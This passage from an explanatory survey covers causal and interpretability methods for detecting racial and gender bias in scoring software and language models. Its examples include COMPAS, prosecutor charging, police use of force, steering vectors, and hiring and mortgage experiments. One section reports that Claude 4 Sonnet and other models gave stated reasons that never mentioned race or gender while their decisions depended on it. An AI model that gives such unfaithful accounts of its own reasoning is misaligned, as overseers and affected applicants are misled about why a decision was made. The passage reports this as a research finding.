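Plečko and Bareinboim trained further models for four choices of permitted pathways. With none permitted, the gap in predictions between white and non-white defendants was smallest, but predictive parity and accuracy were worst. Permitting both the indirect and spurious pathways had the opposite result. The two kinds of parity still conflict, but the choice is easier to discuss, because a judge can more readily form a view on whether courts should use prior offences than on which statistical criterion is fairer.

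Label bias is one of two problems that limit the test. If police arrest non-white people more often for the same behaviour, a model has to reproduce part of that difference to pass the third step.

The test also suits scores better than yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that 60% of experienced applicants and 40% of the others would succeed in a job, whatever their group, and that groups A and B have the same mix of experience as in the invented screen. Experience then causes a four-point gap in success between the groups. An employer that estimates these chances exactly and hires everyone with at least a 50% chance would hire all the experienced applicants and none of the others, producing a 20-point gap in hiring. It would fail the third step only because of its cutoff. A cutoff could also explain part of the difference between COMPAS's 7.7 points and the 5.1 points for reoffending.

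#### Permitting some indirect paths but not others

A court may want to allow one mediator and reject another. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives a rule that permits a path if it passes through at least one permitted variable. Suppose sex affects education, both affect employment, and all three affect salary. If only education is permitted, the rule allows every path from sex to salary that passes through education, including the one that then passes through employment. It rejects the path through employment alone and the direct effect of sex on salary.

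Some choices of permitted variables are harder to test. If employment were permitted but education were not, the path through education and employment would be allowed, but the path from education straight to salary would not. To separate the two, an analyst would need to know a woman's salary if her education had its male value on one path and its female value on the other. The analyst can't learn that from ordinary records without stronger assumptions. Okanović and colleagues show that this problem does not arise if all the causes of each permitted variable that are affected by sex are also permitted.

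### Comparing a language model's pathways with real ones

A scoring algorithm takes an applicant's education and experience as given. A language model that writes a story or fills in a profile may invent those details too, so it can introduce a disparity at several points. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends the decomposition to such models by replacing real data with the model's own output in stages:

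1. Start with survey records of real people, and calculate the three effects.
2. Keep everything real except the outcome, and have the model generate that.
3. Have the model generate the mediators as well.
4. Have the model generate everything, including each person's race or sex, age and other background.

The change at each stage shows where the model departs from reality. For example, given a person's race, sex and age, the model might write a short story that mentions their education, their income and whether they smoke marijuana every month. A second language model then extracts those details from the story.

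Plečko tested ten models that anyone can download, using 8,192 US survey records for each of three topics, marijuana use, diabetes and income. Where a real-world pathway disadvantaged the protected group, the models made the effect larger in 15–44% of cases and reversed it in 7–44%, depending on the model. These shares are rough because they include changes that chance could explain. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their biases than models from different developers.

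In the survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to smoke marijuana monthly, after accounting for age, sex, education and income. When Google's Gemma 3 27B generated the mediators and the outcome, they were 4.3 points more likely. Both effects were statistically significant, which is good evidence that the model relies on a stereotype that the survey contradicts.

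Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B made the opposite mistake about diabetes. Black and Hispanic people in the survey had a risk 5.7 points higher through the direct pathway and 2.7 points higher through education, income, weight and exercise. When the model generated everything, their risk was 1.8 points lower through the direct pathway and 6.3 points lower through those four factors. A developer who checked only for negative stereotypes might miss this error, and a health service that used the model to decide whom to screen for diabetes could overlook the people at greatest risk.

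## Assumptions behind causal claims about race and sex

Decision records show whom an algorithm selected, but not what it would have done with the same people if they had belonged to another group. A causal effect is *identified* when the records and the analyst's stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Otherwise, two explanations can fit every record and still imply different effects, and more records of the same kind won't show which is correct.

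### A qualification that nobody recorded

In the invented hiring screen, the direct effect of group was five percentage points. Suppose that some applicants hold a licence, which raises their chance of a recommendation by 25 points, and that the company's records omit it. At both levels of experience, 60% of group A and 40% of group B hold one.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended |
|---|---|---|
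| Experience, licence | 162 of 180 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Experience, no licence | 78 of 120 (65%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| No experience, licence | 48 of 120 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| No experience, no licence | 12 of 80 (15%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |

Anyone who merges the rows with and without a licence gets back the original table exactly. Yet this software treats the groups alike. The apparent direct effect comes entirely from the licence:

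error = effect of the hidden factor on selection × difference in how common it is = 25 points × 0.20 = 5 points

If group membership affects who gets a licence, the five points are really an indirect effect. Otherwise they are spurious.

An analyst can identify the direct effect if two conditions hold. *Ignorability* means that among applicants who look alike in the records, a person's actual group gives no further information about how the software would treat them as a member of A or of B. *Overlap* means that every kind of applicant appears in both groups. The analyst can check overlap in the data but not ignorability, because it depends on what the data leave out.

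### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented screen, a hidden factor could explain the whole direct effect if the amount it raises selection, multiplied by how much more common it is in group A, comes to five points. A factor that raised selection by only 10 points would have to be 50 points more common in group A. Experience raises selection by 50 points and is 20 points more common in group A, which multiplies to 10 points. A hidden qualification half as important as experience would therefore be enough, so the finding is fragile.

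Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, made similar comparisons for prosecutors in a large US county, using felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 (25,918 cases for race and 34,871 for sex). After adjusting for criminal history, alleged offence, location and other details, they estimated that prosecutors charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than similar women (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7), and Black people 0.8 points less often than similar white people (−1.8 to 0.2). But the data lacked some information that prosecutors may have used, such as forensic evidence.

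The researchers measured the strength of a possible hidden factor by its *partial R²*, the share of the remaining variation that it would explain:

partial R² = (R² with the factor − R² without it) ÷ (1 − R² without it)

If a regression explained 40% of the variation in charging decisions and adding the factor raised this to 46%, the factor's partial R² would be 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 0.1. A second partial R² is needed to measure how well the factor predicts race or sex, because the factor can distort the estimate only if it is related to both charging decisions and race or sex.

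The researchers used the recorded variables to judge how much a hidden factor could change their estimates. A hidden factor as strong as criminal history or the involvement of a weapon could not have reversed either estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offence could have reversed the estimate for race. In an extreme case, a factor as strong as all the recorded variables combined, except the offence, could have raised the race effect above 13 points.

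Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race and sex had limited effects on charging in that county. That conclusion is reasonable if the missing evidence matters about as much as criminal history does, but this assumption can't be tested with the data.

### Reporting a range instead of one number

When the assumptions are too weak to give one value, an analyst can report every value they allow, which is called *partial identification*. In the invented screen, nobody observes how often the software would recommend group B's applicants if it treated them as members of A. Without assumptions, that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Their actual rate is 45%, so the direct effect could be anything from −45 to 55 points. If the analyst assumes that hidden factors change selection by at most 25 points and differ in frequency by at most 20 points, in either direction, the range narrows to 0 to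 10 points.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a way to calculate such ranges for more complicated causal models:

1. A program searches the data for patterns of statistical independence and lists the causal diagrams that could have produced them. The analyst removes any that conflict with background knowledge, such as a diagram in which a criminal record affects someone's age.
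2. The method represents everything hidden as variables with a limited number of states. The researchers prove that this loses nothing. With four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough.
3. A second program repeatedly draws hidden causes and decision rules that fit the data, and calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects each time.
4. The analyst reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

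In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true values of all three effects. The researchers then applied the method to COMPAS, counting a score above 5 as high. The table gives the effects in percentage points. As in the earlier decomposition, the total is the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect.

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Recorded disparity |
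|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants and all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The zeros for race come from the diagram in step 1, not from measurement. The diagram had no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through criminal record, so the whole disparity had to be spurious. The range of 23.5 to 27.7 therefore adds little to the 25.4-point disparity, which anyone can calculate from the records. Plečko and Bareinboim, working with the same county's data, attributed most of the racial gap to direct and indirect effects. The two analyses use diagrams with different arrows, and the narrow range does not reflect that difference. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another search program could produce a different diagram. Their method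 can combine several diagrams, but they used only one for each attribute.

The result for age is more informative. If COMPAS had treated defendants over 30 as if they were younger, their chance of a high score would have been 3 to 45 percentage points higher. Treating younger defendants as if they were over 30 would have changed their chance by −23.5 to 0.1 points, a range that just includes zero. COMPAS probably penalises youth directly, but the size of the penalty is very uncertain. For sex, the ranges for the indirect and spurious effects both include zero.

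These ranges also exclude 5% of the sampled explanations, so they are not guarantees. A court that wanted the worst case would need the smallest and largest values instead.

### When a biased decision creates the records

Adding more variables may not help if an earlier decision determined who appears in the data. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how this can hide discrimination. Suppose officers see 100 white and 100 Black people committing assault, and 100 of each jaywalking. They stop everyone committing assault but only the Black jaywalkers.

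| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Assault: stops, uses of force | 100, 50 | 100, 60 |
| Jaywalking: stops, uses of force | 0, 0 | 100, 20 |
| Force per recorded stop | 50% | 40% |
| Force per person seen | 25% | 40% |

Officers use force more often against Black people than against white people for the same offence. An analyst who has only the stop records, without the offences, would conclude the opposite, because the stops of Black people include many minor incidents in which officers would have left a white person alone.

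Knox and colleagues correct for this using ρ, the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened to a white person in the same situation. For Black people whom officers stopped,

effect of race on force = gap in recorded force rates + ρ × force rate in white stops

Here ρ is 0.5, so the effect is −10 + 0.5 × 50 = 15 points. The second term is needed because a white person whom officers never stopped would have faced no force.

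The correction relies on four assumptions:

- Officers record every encounter in which they use force.
- They never stop a white person in a situation where they would ignore a Black person.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make whatever the person's race as in discriminatory ones.
- Among encounters with the same recorded circumstances, the person's race is as good as random.

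The researchers could learn almost nothing about ρ from stop records, so they took its value from earlier work. They applied the method to about five million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. The ordinary analysis implied that officers had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race, but the researchers' estimate was about 56,000. With their method, the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. In a *Corrigendum* by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), the researchers report that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 for Black people instead of the intended 0.32. Fixing the error changed the affected estimates only slightly.

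The third assumption determines the direction of the error. If the officers who stop the most Black people without good reason are also the most violent, the records can exaggerate bias in the use of force after a stop. Researchers could remove some of this guesswork by using footage from traffic or body cameras to count the people officers saw but did not stop.

*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing (2020)* warns that an effect among people the police have already stopped can't be used as an estimate of the effect among everyone they encounter. It recommends reporting a *causal risk ratio*, which requires weaker assumptions. In the example, a Black person is 1.6 times (40 ÷ 25) as likely as a white person to face force.

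If a recruiter sets a higher bar for women before hiring software scores the applicants, the women who reach the software will be better qualified than the men. Equal scores could then hide a bias against women.

### Which effect can still be estimated

Gaebler and colleagues accept that arrest records can't reveal the combined effect of race on arrests and charges, but they argue that the records can still reveal bias in the decision to charge. A police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads it and decides whether to press charges. By the time the prosecutor learns the person's race, the arrest is already in the past, like the person's criminal history. A biased arrest therefore doesn't prevent a fair comparison of how the prosecutor treats similar files.

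This approach requires *subset ignorability*, which is ignorability among the people who got past the first decision. In tests on simulated data with 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias, an analysis that included both criminal history and the officer's report estimated the prosecutor's bias accurately, however biased the arrests were. Without the report, the analysis underestimated the bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

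In the jaywalking example, an analyst who knew the offences could compare the force rates for assault, 60% and 50%, and correctly find a 10-point effect. But there would be no white jaywalkers to compare with the Black ones, so overlap would fail and the effect among jaywalkers would remain unknown.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, reply that subset ignorability is usually implausible for the police. It holds automatically if stops are unbiased, or if nothing unrecorded influences both the stop and the later use of force. Otherwise, it holds only if different errors cancel exactly. If officers make no discriminatory stops of white people, for example, the assumption requires force to be just as likely in a stop for jaywalking as in one for assault. An officer's suspicion or mood can also affect both decisions but rarely appears in the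 records.

Knox and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases where one officer makes both decisions, and Gaebler and colleagues agree that such cases are difficult. Scoring software is more like the prosecutor, since it receives a file that someone else put together. An investigator who has every input can satisfy subset ignorability exactly, because nothing else systematically affects the output. The comparison will still miss any bias in the file itself, such as a police report that exaggerates what a Black suspect did.

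### The objection that race cannot be switched on its own

All these methods assume that one can sensibly ask what would have happened if someone's race had been different and everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. The philosopher Lily Hu develops the argument in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019). It has five steps:

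1. In the causal model, detecting discrimination means changing a person's race while holding everything else about them fixed.
2. Race is a social category. The institutions, practices and expectations that sort people into races are part of what race is.
3. In the United States, these include unequal access to education, health care and jobs. Someone who holds all of them fixed can change only a surface trait, such as skin colour or a name.
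4. A different response to a surface trait is not enough to make something racial discrimination. An employer who preferred applicants named Katie to those named Claire would be irrational too, but researchers compare Greg with Jamal because of what those names mean in a racially unequal society.
5. Detecting discrimination therefore requires an account of what the category means and a moral theory of how people should be treated. A causal effect provides neither.

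Earlier critics mostly objected that nobody can manipulate race. Kohler-Hausmann's objection would apply even if someone could, because she regards discrimination as a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action.

The fourth and fifth steps seem right. Measuring a difference in treatment cannot establish that the difference is wrong. The third step is less damaging to experiments than it appears. Money is also a social institution, but a researcher can replace a banknote with blank paper and see whether a shopkeeper accepts it. The experiment would explain little about what money is, but the difference in the shopkeeper's response would be real.

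The second step is a bigger problem for causal decompositions, which treat race as one variable and education as another, with an arrow between them. If unequal education is part of what race is, the arrow does not represent a causal effect, and dividing the disparity into direct and indirect effects may be meaningless. The same concern applies to sex if expectations about work and childcare are part of the category. If a study treats biological sex as assigned at conception, the effect of sex includes everything that follows from that assignment, and studies of hiring are rarely about an effect that broad.

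### How much the replies rescue

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study *perceived* race or sex. A recruiter learns an applicant's apparent race after the applicant has finished school, so changing that perception doesn't change the schooling. Their approach gives a clear meaning to experiments that change names and to the prosecutor study. It also fits the legal idea of disparate treatment.

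But this reply applies only to effects that begin with the perception. Changing what a recruiter believes today can't change where an applicant went to school, so the reply gives no meaning to an indirect effect through education. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also challenge the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. One difficulty is that a name can change how a recruiter interprets everything else in a résumé. The recruiter might excuse a gap in employment for Greg but count it against Jamal. An experiment would include this difference in the effect of the name, but it would not show what the recruiter inferred or why.

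Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a set of traits such as skin tone, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which a researcher can change. Knox and colleagues use a version of this idea when they imagine replacing the person in a police encounter with someone of another race. The new person's clothing and dialect may differ too, but the location and any crime stay the same.

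This reply can make more pathways meaningful, because a researcher can study the effect of a neighbourhood or an accent separately. But someone has to decide what belongs in the bundle. In the version of the invented screen that rewards team sports, sport could be part of the group's identity or just a hobby. The effects of separate sticks also may not add up to the effect of the whole bundle, since an employer may react to an accent differently depending on the applicant's skin colour.

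A simpler reply for software is that anyone with access can change an input and observe the output. If changing a postcode lowers a score by ten points, then the postcode had that effect on that file, and showing this requires no theory of race. Of the three replies, this one supports the firmest causal claims.

A difference in an algorithm's output between racial groups doesn't show whether the software responded to race or only to postcode. Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on something correlated with race counts as a decision based on race. Hu argues that separating out the causal effects of race can't answer this, but a theory of race as a social construct can. Developers who want to remove proxies face the same question. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that what counts as a racial proxy is far from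 obvious, even for familiar candidates such as postcodes, income and earlier arrests.

### Choosing which pathways to allow

Even if everyone accepted the causal model of the invented screen, in which 10 points of the disparity run through experience, they could still disagree about whether the company may use experience. The company could show that experienced applicants do better at the job. Members of Group B might reply that they have less experience because other employers refused to hire them. Both could be right, and a better estimate of the 10 points would not settle the disagreement. Hu makes a similar point in the second part of the essay (Phenomenal World, 2019) about methods that measure path-specific effects and keep only those along paths "deemed 'fair'".

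Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect of race on COMPAS scores should count as unfair. If postcode linked race to actual reoffending, they say, one might not call that link unfair, but software that inferred a defendant's postcode could use it to discriminate. This is a moral argument about what software may use, and it doesn't depend on the width of the estimated range. Regoli and colleagues think the questions society has to settle include which causal structure to choose and whether to treat human attributes as causes.

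An investigator also has to choose where the process begins. Gaebler and colleagues note that the starting point could be the charging decision, the arrest, the stop, or the decision to patrol a neighbourhood. Each choice covers a different part of the process, and there is no statistical reason to prefer one. A lawsuit against one prosecutor might need only the charging decision, while a government reviewing its drug policy would probably want to start much earlier.

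In 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession in one county, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates, which gives little sign of disparate treatment. Yet 62% of the 748 people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Whether that disparity is justified depends partly on whether the county should prosecute drug possession at all.

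## Intervening inside the model

An investigator with access to a neural network's internals can change one part of its calculation, run the same input again and compare the outputs. Swapping names in the input can show that a name affects the decision, but not whether the effect comes from the race or sex the name suggests. Changing the model's internal representation of race or sex tests this more directly.

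### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every word (or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. Many concepts correspond to a *direction* in these activations, which is a pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall together. To estimate the direction for a group signal, an investigator can:

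1. Write many pairs of inputs that differ only in the signal, such as a name.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is a *steering vector*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activations are (5, 5) for résumés with group A's names and (2, 1) for the same résumés with group B's names. The steering vector is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8), so an input's position along the direction is

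position = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

Group A's average position is 7, group B's is 2, and the midpoint is 4.5. Now take an applicant with activations of (9, 2), whose position is also 7. The investigator can intervene in two ways:

- *Adding or subtracting the vector* pushes the applicant towards one group. Subtracting (3, 4) gives (6, −2), which has a position of 2, the average for group B. If the decision changes, the output responds to this direction.
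- *Neutralising the direction* moves every applicant to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activations alone. This applicant is 2.5 above the midpoint, so the investigator subtracts 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (7.5, 0). If an existing disparity then disappears, it probably depended on this direction.

Neutralising can distinguish between explanations that look the same from a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose the invented screen that rewards team sports is a language model. It might reward sport itself, or it might reward membership of group A, which it infers from the sport. Removing sport from a résumé would lower the score in both cases. Neutralising the group direction would close the gap only if the model was inferring the group. For this to work, the investigator has to estimate the direction from inputs that don't mention sport.

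### Information that the model may not use

Finding race information inside a model does not show that its decisions depend on race. A model that reads a name usually carries information about it through many layers, whether or not that information affects the answer. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about software that screens résumés.

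A model's decisions can be nearly equal across groups even when its internal activations differ between them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer.

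Failing to find race information doesn't prove much either. Tripathy and Buckmann also used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into separate features that people can try to label. They found no feature that clearly represented race, but pushing the activations along the average difference changed decisions.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used interventions to get around this problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.

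To find out which parts of the model produced this change, they treated each part as a mediator. They kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave one part the activations it had produced for "man", and the resulting change in the output was the indirect effect through that part. To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the sentence and held the part at its "nurse" activations. Because they could run both versions of the same sentence, they didn't have to assume there were no hidden confounders, an assumption that mediation analysis of hiring or court records requires.

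The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 *attention heads*, which control how much each word draws on the others. In a test with longer sentences, changing ten of them had as much effect as changing all 144. Effects were far smaller in a copy of the model with random settings, which is good evidence that the associations came from training. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because "man" states a person's sex and any competent model should then predict "he". Predicting a pronoun is also very different from deciding to reject an applicant.

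A bias may be located in different parts of different models. *What Changed?* (2022) found that the most important heads were in different layers in different models, and that further training or attempts to remove bias may change how these heads behave. An auditor therefore has to repeat the analysis for each version of a model.

### Neutralising race and gender in hiring models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used neutralisation to investigate a disparity in hiring decisions. They took 111 real IT résumés, varied the names and pronouns, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

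With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were under two percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models gave reasons first, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

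Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's careers page that praise diversity, so those passages don't seem to explain the direction.

They could neutralise the race and gender directions only in the four open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They estimated these directions from a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios. Then, at every layer and for every word, they moved the activations to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

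This is evidence about mechanism because the résumés, instructions and company details stayed the same. The strongest support comes from a test without names. The researchers added a line to each résumé about belonging to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges until the researchers neutralised the directions learned from names. If the models had been responding only to those colleges' courses or locations, this should have made little difference. More likely, the models inferred race from the college and used it.

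The intervention may instead have closed the gaps by disrupting the models more generally. Its side effects differed a lot between models. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the prompts with company details.

| Model | Candidates accepted, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6%, 79.3% | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7%, 32.9% | 79.9%, 79.8% |
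| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1%, 86.7% | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5%, 67.0% | 73.2%, 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks think the changes in acceptance mainly reflect the correction of the bias. That correction can't explain all of the change for Gemma-3 12B. With equal numbers in each group, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would add half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, acceptance would rise by only 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The result for Gemma-2 27B is more convincing, because its gap closed while its acceptance rate and knowledge hardly changed. Neutralising an unrelated direction of the same kind would be a useful control, since a disparity that depends on race should remain afterwards.

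A direction found in one setting does not always work in another. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, who removed race information from two smaller models. This cut bias by about half, but the results carried over poorly to prompts in a different format. If neutralising a direction does not remove a gap, the model may not be using the concept, or the investigator may have found only part of how the model represents it.

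### Explanations that leave out the cause

Language models can make biased decisions without mentioning race or gender in their stated reasons, so those reasons don't prove that race played no part, though an employer might offer them as proof. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasons three commercial models gave in tests where the models' decisions were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by another model found any mention of race or gender.

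The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason before answering. It recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They focused on 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision, and the reasoning never mentioned either. When one of these résumés had the name Tamika Williams, the model accepted the candidate, partly on the grounds that skills from government work were transferable. When the same résumé had the name Todd Baker, the model gave the mostly government and military experience as a reason for rejection.

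Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and only the comparison reveals the problem. An explanation that omits race is therefore very weak evidence that race had no effect. Explanations are mainly useful for suggesting further experiments. If the stated reason is a lack of modern technical experience, the investigator can add some to the résumé and see whether the decision changes.

### Measuring how strongly a model responds

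Neutralising a direction can explain a disparity that an investigator has already found. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, add a vector instead, to look for dependence that input swaps might miss. Their test works as follows:

1. Estimate a steering vector for race or gender from a separate set of texts, giving more weight to texts that the model associates strongly with one group.
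2. Remove any direct statement of race or gender from the test cases.
3. Neutralise the direction, then push by an amount λ. The researchers scaled the vector so that λ from −1 to 1 covered the range of signals the model produced on sample texts.
4. Record the output at 11 values of λ and fit a straight line. Its slope is the model's *sensitivity*.

For example, if moving λ from −1 to 1 raised a conviction rate from 40% to 60%, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points per unit. A sensitivity near zero would suggest that the output does not depend on the concept.

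The tests covered four simulated tasks, which were criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. Steering and input swaps both showed little bias in most models on the admissions and medical tasks, which suggests that steering does not find bias everywhere. On credit scoring, changing the stated gender altered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B predicted bad credit by only 0.7 points, but the model's sensitivity was 5.1 points, with higher predictions for men.

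The differences were largest in the trials, where the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The researchers swapped sentences in African American English with sentences in mainstream white English and, separately, changed the defendant's stated race. They also repeated the steering test with a second vector, derived from texts that people had written as themselves or as members of another race. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants or, in the steering tests, more convictions when steering towards the Black end of the scale.

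| Model | Swapping dialect | Swapping stated race | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, swapping dialect produced a gap of about 3 points, and steering gave a sensitivity of nearly 20. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering can reveal dependence on race that ordinary tests miss. But the two numbers have different units, because the sensitivity is the change per unit of λ, while the swap measures the gap between two real sentences. If those sentences were typically 0.15 units of λ apart, a sensitivity of 19.7 would predict the same gap of about 3 points.

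The methods also disagree about who benefits, which is more troubling. Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English slightly more often, but convicted defendants far less often when the prompt described them as Black. In all four models, stating that a defendant was Black reduced convictions, while steering towards the Black end of the scale increased them. Training against obvious discrimination might have made the models convict less often when a prompt mentions race, without removing their associations with dialect. Cyberey and colleagues point out that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in its label. The vectors may also capture features of writing style, such as informality.

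An auditor should therefore choose a test that matches the files the system will receive. If court files state each defendant's race, the steering result would give the wrong direction of bias for these models. If the files contain only transcripts, the dialect swap is the closest match.

### What an artificial push can show

Changing a model's activations may put it into a state that no real input would produce. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 applications with white names that Gemma-3 12B had approved. They added the average difference in activations between Black and white names, multiplied by up to 40. At a multiplier of 40, doing this in some middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. But an ordinary change of name corresponds to a multiplier of about 1, and it had almost no effect on approvals. The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying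 it by 40 made it roughly 40% of their size.

In a placebo test, differences between names from the same racial group were much less effective at changing decisions. This makes it less likely that any change of name would have had the same result. However, these differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them produced a weaker intervention. A stricter placebo would use vectors of equal length, including some in random directions.

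Steering towards Black names turned approvals into denials, but steering towards white names changed few decisions. In Qwen2.5 14B, the pattern was reversed, and steering worked best on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering did not reliably change decisions, and where the model was sensitive to it, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half. Strong steering can therefore disrupt a model's answers without revealing a bias.

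Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs alone is not enough. Their experiment shows that Gemma's decisions can respond to race-related information that has no measurable effect on them in ordinary use, but not that the model discriminates against mortgage applicants. Karvonen and Marks found that models with small gaps in simple prompts developed large ones in realistic prompts, which is a reason to take such hidden links seriously. Their results also show that the direction of bias is hard to predict. Gemma-3 12B favoured Black candidates in their hiring tests, while pushing it towards Black names in the mortgage experiment led to denials, though both results can be right because the tasks are different.

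Karvonen and Marks tried to predict which models would become biased by looking for race and gender features inside them during simple tests. They found a suggestive correlation but tested too few models to draw a firm conclusion. They also could not reliably predict which instructions against bias would stop working.

The best way to check a steering result is to look for ordinary inputs that reproduce it. Cyberey and colleagues did this for credit scoring with first names from US birth records. The more female a name's holders, the further the name lay towards the female end of the steering direction (correlations of 0.70 to 0.82). The researchers then removed the stated gender and added names to the applications:

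| Model | Swapping stated gender | Swapping strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

Negative numbers mean that the model predicted bad credit less often for women. For Llama, the bias measured using names was close to the steering estimate. For the finance model Fin-Llama3, both methods found bias in the same direction. This is good evidence that steering had detected a real bias. It also means that a better choice of inputs could have found the bias without internal access. However, the check covers only gender in credit decisions, and the largest disagreements concerned race in criminal trials.

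The researchers also checked whether steering disturbed the models' use of other information. They calculated the share of the variation in predictions that credit history, savings and similar variables each accounted for by itself (its *first-order Sobol' index*). Adding names changed the five largest shares by up to 0.07, but steering changed them by no more than 0.01, so the steered models were still weighing the applications in much the same way. The vector could still represent something besides gender, such as a trait that none of those variables measures.

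The vectors from different texts usually gave similar results. The main exception was Saul-7B, whose estimates of 19.7 and 4.6 came from different layers and used different scales. Both estimates suggest that steering towards the Black end leads to more convictions, but a court could not rely on either to measure the size of the effect.

### Searching for biases that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true cause of a bias that arose naturally, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Researchers can instead train a model to have a known bias and ask an auditor to find it. Yu and colleagues suggested a similar test for methods that split a disparity by pathway.

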